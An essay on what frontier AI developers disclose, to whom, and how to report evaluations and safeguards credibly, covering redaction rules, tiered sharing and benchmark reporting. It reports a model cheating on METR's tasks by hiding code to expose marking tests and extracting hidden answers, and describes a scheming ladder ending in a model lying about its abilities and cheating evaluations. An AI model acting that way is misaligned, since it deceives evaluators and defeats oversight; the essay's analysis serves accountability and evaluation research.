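# Sharing information about frontier AI models: what developers should disclose, to whom, and how to check that it is accurate

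## What information is shared about frontier models, and why

In frontier AI disclosure, the companies that train the most capable AI models tell others what those models can do, what harm they could cause and what the companies have done to prevent it. The recipients include regulators, government testers, rival companies, business customers, researchers and the public. Companies publish some of this information, send some to governments in confidence, and keep much of it to themselves.

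### Basic terms

A *frontier model* is a general-purpose AI model at or near the most capable of its time. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) similarly describes frontier models as those that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". Which models qualify changes as the technology improves. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, was a frontier model that year but no longer is. Lawmakers need a fixed threshold, and they often base it on the amount of computing used in training. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 provisionally set the threshold at more than $10^{26}$ operations (Federal Register, 2023).

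The *developer* is the company that trains the model, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. A *downstream developer* builds a product on someone else's model. For example, a firm might sell hospitals a note-taking assistant that runs on a model rented from OpenAI.

A *capability evaluation* tests what a model can do, especially whether it can do something dangerous. For example, testers might give the model a program with a known security flaw and see whether it can break in. *Elicitation* is the effort testers make to bring out the model's full ability. In the break-in test, they might let the model run code and make fifty attempts instead of asking it once. If testers put little effort into elicitation, a low score is only weak evidence that the model lacks the ability.

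A *safeguard* is any measure that lowers the risk from a model, such as training it to refuse certain requests, filtering its output, monitoring its users or restricting access. For example, Anthropic limited the release of its Mythos Preview model in April 2026 because the model could find and exploit software vulnerabilities, as NHPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) reports. A *system card*, also called a model card, is the public document in which a developer reports a model's tests, risks and safeguards at release. OpenAI published one for GPT-4.

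### What only the developer can see

A 2023 UK government paper described a "large information asymmetry" between the companies that build frontier systems and the people who oversee or use them. Much of this asymmetry is unavoidable, because the developer chose the training data, watched the training run, kept unreleased versions of the model, holds the usage logs, and knows which tests went badly. Everyone else has only what the developer tells them and, in some cases, access to the finished model.

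Mulani and Whittlestone argued in *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK* (2023) that access to the model would not close the gap. Officials may lack the expertise to run some of the evaluations that the developer has already run. Some facts, such as how much computing the training took, cannot be learned by questioning the model. And access to a trained model comes too late for a government that wanted to know what was coming. They called this last problem a "foresight gap" and thought it was getting worse, because developers used to disclose computing and design details with each large release, but OpenAI declined to do so for GPT-4, citing competition and safety.

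Outsiders know least about models that a company uses only internally. Once a model is on sale, users complain about it, researchers test it and journalists write about it, whether or not the developer cooperates. Outsiders have no such sources for a model that only the company's staff use. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), governments cannot reliably tell which of these models exist, what they can do, how staff use them, or whether the company follows its own safety rules.

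Public records of AI accidents do not supply this missing information either. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) looks at the AI Incident Database, which held more than 2,000 reports at the time. The database covers tangible harms from deployed systems, but it does not track vulnerabilities, anticipated risks or near-misses, which a developer would know about first.

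Meanwhile, the other parties have to make decisions with less information. A regulator has to judge whether a company's precautions are good enough without having seen them fail. Government testers with a few weeks of access have to choose which dangers to look for, and they would choose better if they knew where the developer's own tests had found something odd. A rival developer may have the same flaw in its model without knowing to look for it. The firm selling to hospitals has to decide whether the model is fit for doctors to use, but it has never seen the conversations in which the model went wrong. Members of the public have the least information, and they have to decide whether to use the model and how far to believe the people selling it.

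### The case for disclosing, and the case for holding back

Kolt and colleagues give three purposes for reporting: to make people aware of risks, to push developers towards better safety practices, and to give policymakers enough visibility to regulate sensibly. The first and third follow almost directly from the information asymmetry between developers and outsiders. For example, a national security agency can propose further tests of a new biological capability only if it learns of the capability.

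The argument for the second purpose is that developers have a reason to run better tests if they know outsiders will read the results. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) adds that competition for a reputation as "best in class" could lead companies to improve their internal practices. This is plausible, and Kolt and colleagues point to aviation, healthcare and finance as industries where reporting and a culture of safety go together. But this analogy with older industries does not show whether disclosure has changed what any AI developer does.

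There are also serious reasons to withhold some information. A summary can warn people that a model can help with a dangerous task, but a detailed account of how testers got it to help could teach someone to do the same. In 2023, the UK government suggested that companies publish summary results but keep detailed elicitation techniques out of public reports. It also said that detailed descriptions of how a developer built a model could make it easier for others to build a similar one. The risk that people will use true information to cause harm is called an *information hazard*. Companies also have ordinary commercial reasons for secrecy, and they have an incentive to present these as concerns about information hazards.

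Mulani and Whittlestone worry that if a company must hand over every evaluation it runs, and a bad result brings trouble, its easiest response is to run fewer evaluations. A badly designed duty to disclose could therefore leave both the recipients and the developer knowing less about the model. Mulani and Whittlestone suggest assurances about how the government may use the information, and possibly some protection from liability.

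### Publication, sharing, reporting and response

People call nearly all of this "information sharing", which makes rules harder to write and follow. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body through which leading developers exchange safety information, since March 2025 under a formal agreement. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) separates three activities. The table follows the Forum's comparison of those three and adds a fourth, publication, based mostly on the UK government's 2023 paper.

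| Activity | Timing | Direction | Purpose | Actors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publication | Mostly at a model's release | Developer to everyone | Public scrutiny; informed choices by users | Developers, users, researchers, the public |
| Information sharing | Ongoing | Many directions | Collective learning and prevention | Industry, researchers, government |
| Incident reporting | After an incident, within a defined period | One way, typically from company to authority | Awareness and oversight of safety and security | Regulators, oversight bodies |
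| Incident response | In real time, once someone has identified an incident | Depends on the case | Containing the harm and repairing the damage | Internal teams, affected parties |

Suppose a developer discovers a way of phrasing requests that gets past its model's refusals and makes the model help with cyberattacks. Nobody has used the phrasing in an attack yet. Telling other developers, so that they can check their own models, is information sharing. A month later, a criminal finds the same phrasing and uses it to break into a water company. If the break-in meets the definition of an incident in a law that applies to the developer, the developer must send an authority an incident report. Fixing the weakness and cutting off the criminal's account are incident response, which may also include calling the water company and the police long before anyone drafts a report. When the next model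 comes out, the developer might state in the system card that it found and fixed a weakness of this type, without printing the phrasing.

Rules for one channel can reduce sharing through another. The Forum warns that if telling a competitor about a flaw automatically triggers a duty to report it to a regulator, companies will tell their competitors less. It also warns against assuming that an authority can act on reports just because companies are required to send them.

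The line between sharing and reporting is less settled than it looks in the table, and the main dispute is over near-misses. The Forum thinks most near-misses should be shared voluntarily, because a broad duty to report them would produce so many minor reports that authorities would struggle to find the serious ones. The UK government's 2023 paper listed near-misses alongside actual incidents as things companies should report to government, and Kolt and colleagues also include them in the information governments should get. The Forum's members are the companies that would have to file the reports. Their concern about volume is still reasonable, but it seems to me a stronger argument against using one heavy procedure for everything than against telling the authority at all. Under a purely voluntary arrangement, a government learns of a near-miss only if the company decides to disclose it.

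### How the practice grew

System cards developed from model cards, which Mitchell, Wu and colleagues proposed in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018). Worried about bias, they asked developers to attach a one- or two-page card to every model they release. Commercial face-recognition systems had failed to detect the face of Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT, and people discovered such errors only after the systems were in use. The card's nine sections therefore include the model's intended use, the data used to test it, and results for different groups of people. The paper's two sample cards described a model that detects smiling faces and one that detects toxic comments.

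The format of early model cards suits a model built for one task. A frontier model has too many intended uses for a short list, and its most worrying abilities may be ones that nobody planned. Developers also wrote the early cards only for the public, but some findings about a frontier model are better shared with just a few recipients.

In July 2023 several leading companies voluntarily promised to address both problems. In the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), they promised to publish reports on all significant new models, including tests for dangerous capabilities "to the extent that these are responsible to publicly disclose". They also promised to work towards sharing information with each other and with governments about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards. The promises covered only models more powerful than any then on the market.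 GovAI's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* reports that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum five days later, and suggests that the White House's endorsement might ease fears that antitrust law forbade such cooperation.

The UK government's paper followed on 27 October 2023, days before an international summit on AI safety. Its main addition was a reporting schedule, under which companies would tell governments about a model before training it, update them during training, and report again at deployment. Governments would receive fuller reports, and the public more general ones. The paper was explicitly a menu of optional practices.

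Three days later, the United States went further with Executive Order 14110, which told the Secretary of Commerce to require companies to report on an ongoing basis. The reports were to cover training plans, who held the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and how they protected them, and the results of *red-teaming*, in which testers attack a model or try to make it misbehave. Until official testing guidance existed, companies were to include any results on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influence over real or virtual events, and self-replication. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report those clusters.

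President Trump ended this duty when he revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). CIO Dive reported that his administration considered the requirement to submit safety tests overly burdensome and bad for innovation.

In May 2024, sixteen companies from North America, Europe, the Middle East and Asia signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), AGORA's copy of the text, contains the clearest early statement of two-tier disclosure. Companies would be publicly transparent about how they manage severe risks, except where that would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the benefit to society. They would still share more detailed information that they could not publish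 with "trusted actors", including their home governments. The weakness is that each company decides what falls under the exception.

The European Union and US states have since imposed binding duties. The US federal government has returned to the subject with a voluntary scheme. An order of June 2026 invites developers to give it 30 days of access to certain new models before other trusted partners receive them. The Congressional Research Service notes that, because the scheme is voluntary, major developers may decline to take part.

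Developers now have to decide what to disclose to whom, because the same test result may be useful to a regulator, dangerous if made public and commercially valuable to a rival. It is harder to establish that the information is true and that the recipient can use it. The Seoul signatories promised only to explain how, "if at all", outsiders help assess the risks of their models and check that they follow their own frameworks.

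## Deciding who should receive which information

A developer can usually give different audiences different versions of a finding. For example, it can send a regulator the full result, tell a rival only what the rival needs to check its own model, and publish a summary. Deciding who should get which version is difficult, and a developer with no fixed method for doing so will find it easy to withhold embarrassing information by calling it dangerous.

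### A sorting procedure

For each finding, and for each party that might receive it, the developer can:

1. name the decision that the recipient faces;
2. find the least information that would change that decision;
3. judge the harm if the information leaked;
4. choose how precise to be, which channel to use and when to send it;
5. record what it withheld from whom, and why.

The first step keeps the developer from sending information merely because it has it. A thousand pages of raw test logs would not help a government tester choose what to attack or a hospital supplier choose a model. The Frontier Model Forum warns that under vague sharing arrangements, participants get reports with no clear bearing on their decisions, while the party that most needs a warning may never get one because nobody has named it as the recipient.

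For the second step, the developer can ask whether the recipient would act differently if the fact were different. A regulator judging a filter needs to know how often it fails, but would probably reach the same decision whatever the filter's internal design, so the developer can leave the design out. However, the developer has to guess how the recipient reasons, and has an interest in underestimating what the recipient needs. Recipients therefore need a way to ask for more information, and enough knowledge to ask for the right things. Kolt and colleagues propose giving part of this job to independent experts, who would advise governments on what developers should report.

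At the third step, there are four kinds of harm to consider. A leak can teach someone to misuse the model, expose weaknesses in the developer's security, give trade secrets to a competitor, or reveal what identifiable people typed into the model. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, from March 2025, adds the *attention hazard*, which is related to the information hazard but milder: a report that contains no instructions can still alert people to a possible misuse. The published schemes barely address privacy, although some of them could transfer personal data. For example, the biosecurity records that Kolt and colleagues propose sending to other developers include violations of usage policies. Another developer could learn the pattern of misuse from these records without the users' names.

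When information is too dangerous to publish in full immediately, the developer can often share it in less detail, through a more restricted channel, or later. For example, a trick for getting past a filter may be too dangerous to publish this month, but the developer could give it to government testers through a secure channel now, or publish it next year after repairing the filter. Pistillo and Stix (2024), in *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing*, borrow the *tearline* from intelligence agencies. A tearline is a portion of a secret report that gives the substance without the sources or methods, so that more people can read it and act on it. Mulani and Whittlestone suggest handling rules like the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of colour labels from cybersecurity that show how widely a recipient may share information.

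The fifth step matters most when someone later asks whether the developer had a good reason for its silence.

### Sorting by subject or by detail

The published schemes agree that different recipients should get different information, but they disagree about how to divide it. Kolt and colleagues divide it mainly by subject. Information about how a company builds and deploys its models, such as architecture, training data and upcoming training runs, goes only to governments. Information about risks, harms and safeguards goes to governments, independent experts and other developers. A developer receives information only if it also contributes, which gives companies a reason to join and keeps out free riders. The scheme has no separate tier for the public.

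The two subjects overlap, as Kolt and colleagues admit. A new technique for making a model follow instructions, for example, is a safeguard but also improves the product. Sorting by subject also protects trade secrets better than it prevents misuse. In the paper's biology appendix, an evaluation of how well the model designs experiments goes only to governments, while evidence that the model can tell someone how to make a pandemic pathogen also goes to rival companies and outside experts. This follows the rule, since the second item concerns risk, but it gives the more dangerous information to the larger audience. Kolt and colleagues expect the outside experts to maintain very good security.

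The Forum's tiers for biological safety evaluations differ mainly in how much detail each audience would receive. The public would learn the research question, the general method, the participants' expertise, the main findings and the study's limitations. Trusted networks, which include government agencies, selected researchers and other developers, would also see the full threat models (accounts of who might cause harm and how), the detailed methods and the techniques for bringing out the model's abilities. Only the few parties that need them to make a decision would see specific vulnerabilities, training data and private datasets. Information moves to a wider audience only when there is high confidence that this will not create a hazard.

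Many experts wanted developers to publish their elicitation techniques, but the Forum's members did not reach enough consensus to recommend this. The brief instead suggests publishing something more general, such as the number of hours the testers spent.

Eight of the Forum's eighteen categories can change tier depending on the result. If a test finds an exploitable weakness, even the name of the tested model may become too sensitive to publish. If a company claims that its model lacks a dangerous ability, some experts want the company to reveal more than usual, so that outsiders can check the claim. And if the model has crossed a danger threshold, the researchers may publish little beyond the overall risk level.

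Publishing less about successful attempts to get weapons advice than about failed ones is a sensible reply to the objection that disclosure helps attackers, because a failed attempt teaches an attacker little, while a successful one could serve as a recipe. But the public then learns least when the results are most worrying, and a company that wanted to hide a bad result could follow the same rule. Withholding details also makes it harder to improve the tests. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) points out that developers sometimes test under severe time pressure, and that more detailed reports would let a wider range of experts suggest improvements to the methods. A one-line summary of a test doesn't give those experts enough information to do this.

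### How early to share

Several of the schemes deal with information that exists before a model is finished. Mulani and Whittlestone proposed that a company send the UK government a "training run report" before training, then fuller versions during training, before deployment and afterwards. They wanted the government to have at least a month's notice before training and another month before deployment. The report would cover every evaluation and its result, the amount of computing, the chips and the location of the data centre. A team of three people in the government's Office for Artificial Intelligence would read it. Regulators and national security advisers would get the team's recommendations but generally not the reports. This keeps the number of readers small, but much of the government would then depend on what three people notice.

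Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, goes through eight things that a company could share before a run starts:

- the expected dates of training;
- the expected amount of computing;
- a description of the training data;
- the capability and risk level that the company predicts;
- how it will watch for surprises during the run;
- the location, ownership and power supply of the computing cluster;
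- its security measures;
- who will test the model, with what resources and for how many weeks.

He argues that this adds little work, because a company planning an expensive run already has all this information. Officials could also check some items against others. A model's capability depends fairly predictably on computing, data and training time, so officials should ask why if a company forecasts a modest model from an enormous run. A company could still submit false numbers that are consistent, but inventing four figures that fit together is harder than inventing one.

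Belfield is less helpful on what to publish. For five of the eight items, he concludes only that commercial sensitivity must be weighed against the benefit to society. He is more definite about security, where he says a company could tell the public whether it considers its protections sufficient and describe them to its home government. He also sees little reason to hide testing arrangements, since companies already include them in their system cards afterwards.

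Pistillo and Stix propose that developers report capabilities when they find them rather than on fixed dates. Their scheme covers only what developers tell trusted bodies before deployment. It uses the idea of a *precursory capability*, a simpler skill without which a more dangerous one is impossible. They compare this to burglary: a thief cannot break into a vault without locksmithing skills, and cannot pick locks without knowing how to handle tools. Companies would map these skills in zones leading up to a "red line", and report each one as soon as an internal test detected it.

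The worked example is *scheming*, in which a model covertly pursues goals that its developers did not intend. At the mildest level, the model can reason about itself and achieve goals. At the second level, it can reason about the need to undermine human oversight, and at the third, it can lie about its own abilities. At the most severe level, it can cheat on its evaluations without anyone noticing. Government AI safety institutes would receive the reports and protect each one more strictly the closer the reported capability was to the red line, formally classifying the report if necessary.

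The idea is attractive because a warning issued only when a model reaches the red line comes late. But it requires a map of the skills that lead to that line, and Pistillo and Stix offer their map for scheming only as an illustration. It also works best if models gain these skills one at a time and tests catch the early ones. A single training run could add several skills at once, and the first and last warnings would then come at the same time.

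Another objection to early reports is that disclosure speeds up a race. If a company hears that its rival has reached a new capability, it may cut its safety work to catch up. For this reason, Shevlane and colleagues suggested that developers wait until deployment before sharing detailed results. Pistillo and Stix reply that a government institute does not compete with the companies, so a developer can warn it early without warning rivals. That seems right as long as the institute keeps the information secret. Choosing who receives a report may also do more to prevent a race than redacting it, because just learning that a company has reached a capability may be enough to alarm a competitor.

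### What redaction can and cannot solve

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) limits what developers may redact from documents they publish to comply with its transparency requirements. A developer may remove only what it must to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

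Letting developers withhold information on grounds of public safety or national security answers the objection that disclosure helps attackers. A cybersecurity exemption covers attacks on the developer, such as theft of the model. An exemption for trade secrets addresses concerns about competitors, but leaves open what counts as a secret. Belfield gives reasons to be sceptical of some claims that information is sensitive. A company might say this about the location of its largest data centre, yet satellite images can show the gas turbines beside it. Companies also call their training data commercially sensitive, while critics allege that openness would reveal copyrighted material and provide evidence for lawsuits; both explanations could be true.

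Besides redacting parts of a document, a developer can protect trade secrets by sharing a description that omits them. Kolt and colleagues propose that a developer describe a hazardous use of its model to other companies without revealing the architecture, training methods or data. Most safety findings remain useful without these details. For example, a rival can learn that a filter misses requests in a certain form without learning how the developer built the filter.

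The law does not list fear of a lawsuit or damage to a company's reputation as grounds for redaction. It is right not to, because almost any bad result could lead to either. But a company that expects punishment for its test results may test less. Kolt and colleagues propose *safe harbours*, rules that protect a company from liability arising from its participation in reporting. Pistillo and Stix find examples to follow in other fields. When a company voluntarily discloses a violation, the US Environmental Protection Agency waives the part of the penalty that reflects the violation's gravity. In European cartel cases, only the first company to bring sufficient evidence gets complete immunity.

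These examples concern companies that confess to breaking a rule. Failing a safety test usually doesn't break a rule, so a safe harbour for AI developers could be narrower. It could stop anyone from using the act of reporting against the company, while leaving the company responsible for what it does after learning the result. A broader safe harbour would let a developer report a dangerous flaw, release the model anyway and claim protection.

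Pistillo and Stix also suggest a firewall within the EU's AI Office, which both studies models and enforces the law. Its technical staff could receive sensitive findings and pass them on only in a form that does not identify the company. Companies might then report more candidly, but the enforcement team could not make a company fix a problem without knowing which company had it.

To protect a developer's reputation, Kolt and colleagues suggest removing its name from reports to other companies and outside experts, while still showing it to governments with good security. They concede that readers may guess the name from the kind of tests described. Readers would probably often guess correctly, because there are only a handful of frontier developers.

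The last objection is that a company can use these exceptions to hide bad results. California's duty to describe and justify each redaction helps, and so does the five-year rule, because a company has a reason to be careful if it knows an investigator may later read the full text. But the phrase "to the extent permitted" lets a developer say very little about a redaction if it claims that even a description would be dangerous. Andrea Martinez writes in a law review that it is unclear which justifications will suffice and how much a developer may remove. The trade-secrets ground covers only the developer's own secrets, so a company that wants to protect a supplier's secrets has to argue that some other law requires it.

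The developer can fill some of these gaps by keeping a log of what it withholds. Each entry would give the item, the recipient who did not get it, the specific harm the developer feared, the person who decided, and a date for revisiting the decision. The harm should be described precisely enough for a reviewer to check, as in "these prompts produce usable advice on growing a pathogen" rather than "public safety." The reviewer should also compare how much detail the developer publishes about tests that went well and tests that went badly. If it publishes sample prompts only for the tests its model passed, it may have a good reason, but it should have to show what someone could do with the prompts it withheld.

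A developer should take care with confidential reports too, because more than one office may read them. California authorities may pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains that they must first consider the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. That duty is weaker than a duty to keep the reports confidential.

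### An invented example

In this invented example, a developer tests the filter that should stop its model from helping with biological weapons four weeks before the model's release. Of 500 harmful prompts, 60 (12%) get a useful answer. Most of the 60 reword the request in the same way. Engineers retrain the filter and repeat the test, and 10 prompts (2%) get through.

The percentage alone would mislead a regulator. An attacker can try more than once, and if each attempt had an independent 12% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten attempts would work is

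$$1 - 0.88^{10} \approx 0.72.$$

At a failure rate of 2%, the chance that at least one of ten independent attempts succeeds is about 0.18. Real attempts are not independent, since someone who knows the trick will succeed much more often than someone who doesn't. The least information that would change the regulator's decision therefore includes what the 12% measures and how serious the 60 answers were.

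| Recipient | Decision it faces | What it receives | What the developer leaves out | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Whether the developer's case for release is good enough | Both failure rates, the seriousness of the answers, the remaining risk and why the developer accepts it | The prompts and the filter's design, unless the regulator asks | In the risk report, before release |
| Government testers | What to attack in the time available | The trick, sample prompts and answers, and access to the model with the old and new filters | Training methods; anything that identifies a user | Within days of confirming the failure |
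| Other developers | Whether their own filters have the same flaw | A description of the trick that lets them test for it | The harmful answers, the model's design and its release date | A general warning at once; the trick after the repair, or sooner if it works on their models |
| Downstream developers | Whether to adopt the model and whether to add their own filter | That the filter had a weakness in biology, which version fixes it and what risk remains | The trick and the prompts | Before they move customers to the new model |
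| Public | Whether to trust the model and the developer's claims | The type of test, the number of prompts, both failure rates, the test's limits and a note on what is missing | The trick and the prompts | At release, in the system card |

In the European Union, the regulator's row corresponds to the Model Report. Kennedys' *Transparency, copyright, security* explains that this report covers each model's risk assessment and safeguards, and that the developer must be able to show why the risks are acceptable. In California, the developer would not have to file an incident report for the failed test, because the California Legislature defined a critical safety incident by actual harm or by a model that dangerously deceives its developer, and neither has happened here. If the company is large enough to fall under the law's stricter duties, it would still have to publish a summary of its catastrophic-risk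 assessment when it releases the model.

The row for other developers is the most debatable. The Frontier Model Forum's 2025 tiers put specific vulnerabilities in the private category. A trusted network could be told that a weakness exists, but not which model has it or what the method is, so a rival could do little with the warning. *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, from February 2026, reports that the Forum's members have since gone further and shared collections of *jailbreaks*, which are methods of getting past a model's safeguards. It does not say how many, or how quickly. In the invented case, sharing the trick seems right, because the other companies cannot test for it without knowing what it is, and they would learn almost nothing from a failed filter about how to build a more capable model.

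Downstream developers need to be told about problems with a model without having to ask. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the EU Code of Practice lets them request a model's documentation, which they should normally receive within 14 days, but a firm that doesn't know anything is wrong may not know to ask.

Suppose the retraining fails, the rate stays at 12%, and the company releases the model anyway. The Forum advises developers not to publish an exploitable vulnerability until they have fixed it, which would give a company that never repairs its filter a reason never to mention the problem. The Forum also suggests sharing information more widely after a preset time, such as 12 months, but a newer model could replace this one by then.

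It is better to publish the 12% figure at release and withhold the trick. An attacker gains little from the figure, since anyone who tries a filter can find out that it sometimes fails. Customers and journalists, however, learn something they could not easily establish themselves. Withholding the figure would also carry a legal risk in California, where developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. A system card that called this filter "robust" would be hard to defend under that exception.

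## Reporting test results and safeguards so that a reader can judge them

If the developer in that invented example prints the 12% failure rate in its system card, readers can't judge the figure unless they also know how the testers chose the prompts, what counted as a useful answer and whether customers will get the same filter. Readers need similar details for every test result in a system card.

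*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a checklist for answering these questions, developed in consultation with 23 experts from governments, civil society, universities and AI companies. Version 1 has 28 criteria. A report earns one point for each criterion it satisfies, or half a point if it gives only the minimum for that criterion. The checklist covers *benchmarks* (fixed sets of questions or tasks) on chemical and biological misuse, but most of it would work for other dangers. The table summarizes it.

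| Item | What the report should state |
|---|---|
| Threat | Who might cause harm, how, and which ability of the model would help them |
| Tasks | Their number and format, one sample with an answer, and any change from the published version of the test |
| Model version | The exact version, and whether customers get the same one |
| Elicitation | Prompts, tools, fine-tuning, attempts per question and limits on computing |
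| Scoring | Who or what marked the answers, by which rules, and how far the markers agreed |
| Result | The average and the best score, and scores under other test conditions |
| Uncertainty | The number of runs, and a range around the score |
| Human comparison | Who took the test, with what qualifications, time, aids and pay, or why nobody did |
| Interpretation | What the developer concluded, what result would have changed its mind, and whether it registered this in advance |

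All of this has to be in the report itself, because readers should not have to assemble the evidence from several documents. A developer that uses a published test, for example, gets no credit for the human scores in the original paper unless it repeats them in the report. The developer may omit a detail that would help an attacker if it shows the detail to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and includes that body's statement about it.

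STREAM grades only the reporting, so a developer could get full marks for a clear account of a bad test. This is deliberate, because a clear account lets an outsider notice that the test is bad.

Reports on tests of *agents*, models that use software tools to act over many steps, need more detail. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) lists the agent's reliability, the design of the software around the model (its *scaffolding*), and the configuration of the *sandbox*, the isolated computer environment in which the agent works.

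### Connecting a score to a decision

McCaslin and colleagues illustrate their criteria with invented reports. In one, the threat is a small group with about $15,000 and no more than an undergraduate science degree, trying to make a dangerous pathogen. Laboratory technique is a major obstacle for such people, so the developer tests whether the model can troubleshoot experiments. Before the test, the developer registers that a score below 60%, the average for science undergraduates, would be strong evidence that the model lacks expert-level skill. The questions are multiple-choice and easier than real laboratory work, so a model that fails them would presumably fail in the laboratory too. A higher score would only lead to more testing, because a model might pass them and still be no use in the laboratory.

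I would look first for the last item in the table, the result that would have changed the developer's mind. In another of the invented reports, the developer tells UK AISI and CAISI before testing that it will raise the model's risk level if at least three of five conditions hold. One condition is that the model beats the average human expert on two or more benchmarks, and another is that attackers get past the safeguards at least 40% of the time. Without such a commitment, a developer can find a reason to discount almost any bad result after seeing it. McCaslin and colleagues let developers revise their interpretation later, as long as they acknowledge the change.

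They also ask how long the safety team had to consider the results before release, and whether anyone disagreed about what the results meant. A developer could answer both questions in a few sentences. A reader who learns that the team had only two days will reasonably trust the conclusion less.

### Small changes to the test or the model

OpenAI's report on its o3 model included a virology troubleshooting test made by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. Both o3 and its predecessor, o1, scored 59%, which suggests no progress. OpenAI had used a version in which the model picks one correct answer. When SecureBio later ran its recommended version, in which the model must find all the correct answers, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* suggests that the easier version may have reached a ceiling, so that better models no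 longer score higher. SecureBio published its recommended method only after the o3 report, so OpenAI could not have flagged the difference at the time, but it could have warned that an easy format may hide improvement.

The name of a model can also be ambiguous. Epoch AI, a research organisation, found that people disagreed about how good Anthropic's Mythos Preview was at hacking partly because they were talking about different versions of it. Some benchmark results came from an early internal version that performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The version Anthropic gave to its partners in April 2026 was much stronger. Including an exact version name and a date with each set of results would have prevented much of the confusion.

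### How scoring rules change the answer

METR (2026), a non-profit that tests frontier models, tried to estimate the *time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol from a set of software tasks. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Sol cheated on the tasks more often than any public model that METR had tested with the same basic agent software. In one case, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests used to mark it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

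METR therefore had to decide what to do with the attempts in which it caught the model cheating:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

For the middle row, testers discarded awkward data, which left several of the longest and most informative tasks with no results. As a result, the top of the interval is nearly 900 times the bottom. For comparison, METR had estimated 162 minutes for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes.

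The choice also changes how Sol ranks against its competitors. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that 11.3 hours puts Sol about level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Mythos. A developer could quote the largest figure to impress customers, or the smallest to reassure a regulator, without lying about what the test produced.

METR published all three results but considered none of them a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research, basing this mainly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI progress. A system card that quotes METR's conclusion should include this reasoning, because otherwise readers will assume that the conclusion was based on the 11.3-hour result.

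Counting cheating as failure seems right if the question is whether the model can do the work as instructed. It works less well for estimating an upper limit on ability, since a model that cheated might also have been able to solve the task honestly. The amount of cheating is also a safety finding, and a single time horizon does not show it. Developers should choose the rule for scoring cheating before the test, state how often they detected cheating, and show how much the result changes under the other rules.

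### How the test software changes the answer

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small, unfamiliar games in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal without instructions. ARC Prize, the organisation behind it, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 with two *harnesses*, the software that passes information between the model and the test. With ARC Prize's Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condense long conversations.

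ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it answers. Four of them are enough to show the pattern:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The harness made more difference than the effort setting. Astra did better on the second harness with no reasoning effort than on the first with maximum effort. The 99.9% run also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000 for the 62.7% run.

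OpenAI announced Astra's 99.9% score in a sentence that did not name the harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that news outlets, including The Next Web itself, then compared this score with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, which is still a huge improvement, so the careless comparison was unnecessary. OpenAI knew how much harness settings mattered, because it had published *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* about Sol in July 2026.

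ARC Prize argues that the two harnesses measure different things. The Standard harness compares models from different companies under the same conditions, and the other shows what a model can do with the features its maker built for it. For a benchmark of general ability, a system card should report both scores. For a test of dangerous ability, the higher score matters more, because an attacker will use whatever software works best.

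The human comparison needs the same care. ARC Prize states in its summary that Astra needed fewer actions than "the median tested human" on 96% of levels. Later in the article, it explains that the baseline for each level is the median among players who completed it, which excludes everyone who failed. If anything, this exclusion makes the baseline harder to beat, but a reader could not know about it from the summary. ARC Prize also describes who took the test (about 500 members of the public, not selected for skill at puzzles) and what it paid them, which is the kind of detail STREAM asks for.

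### How much a few runs can show

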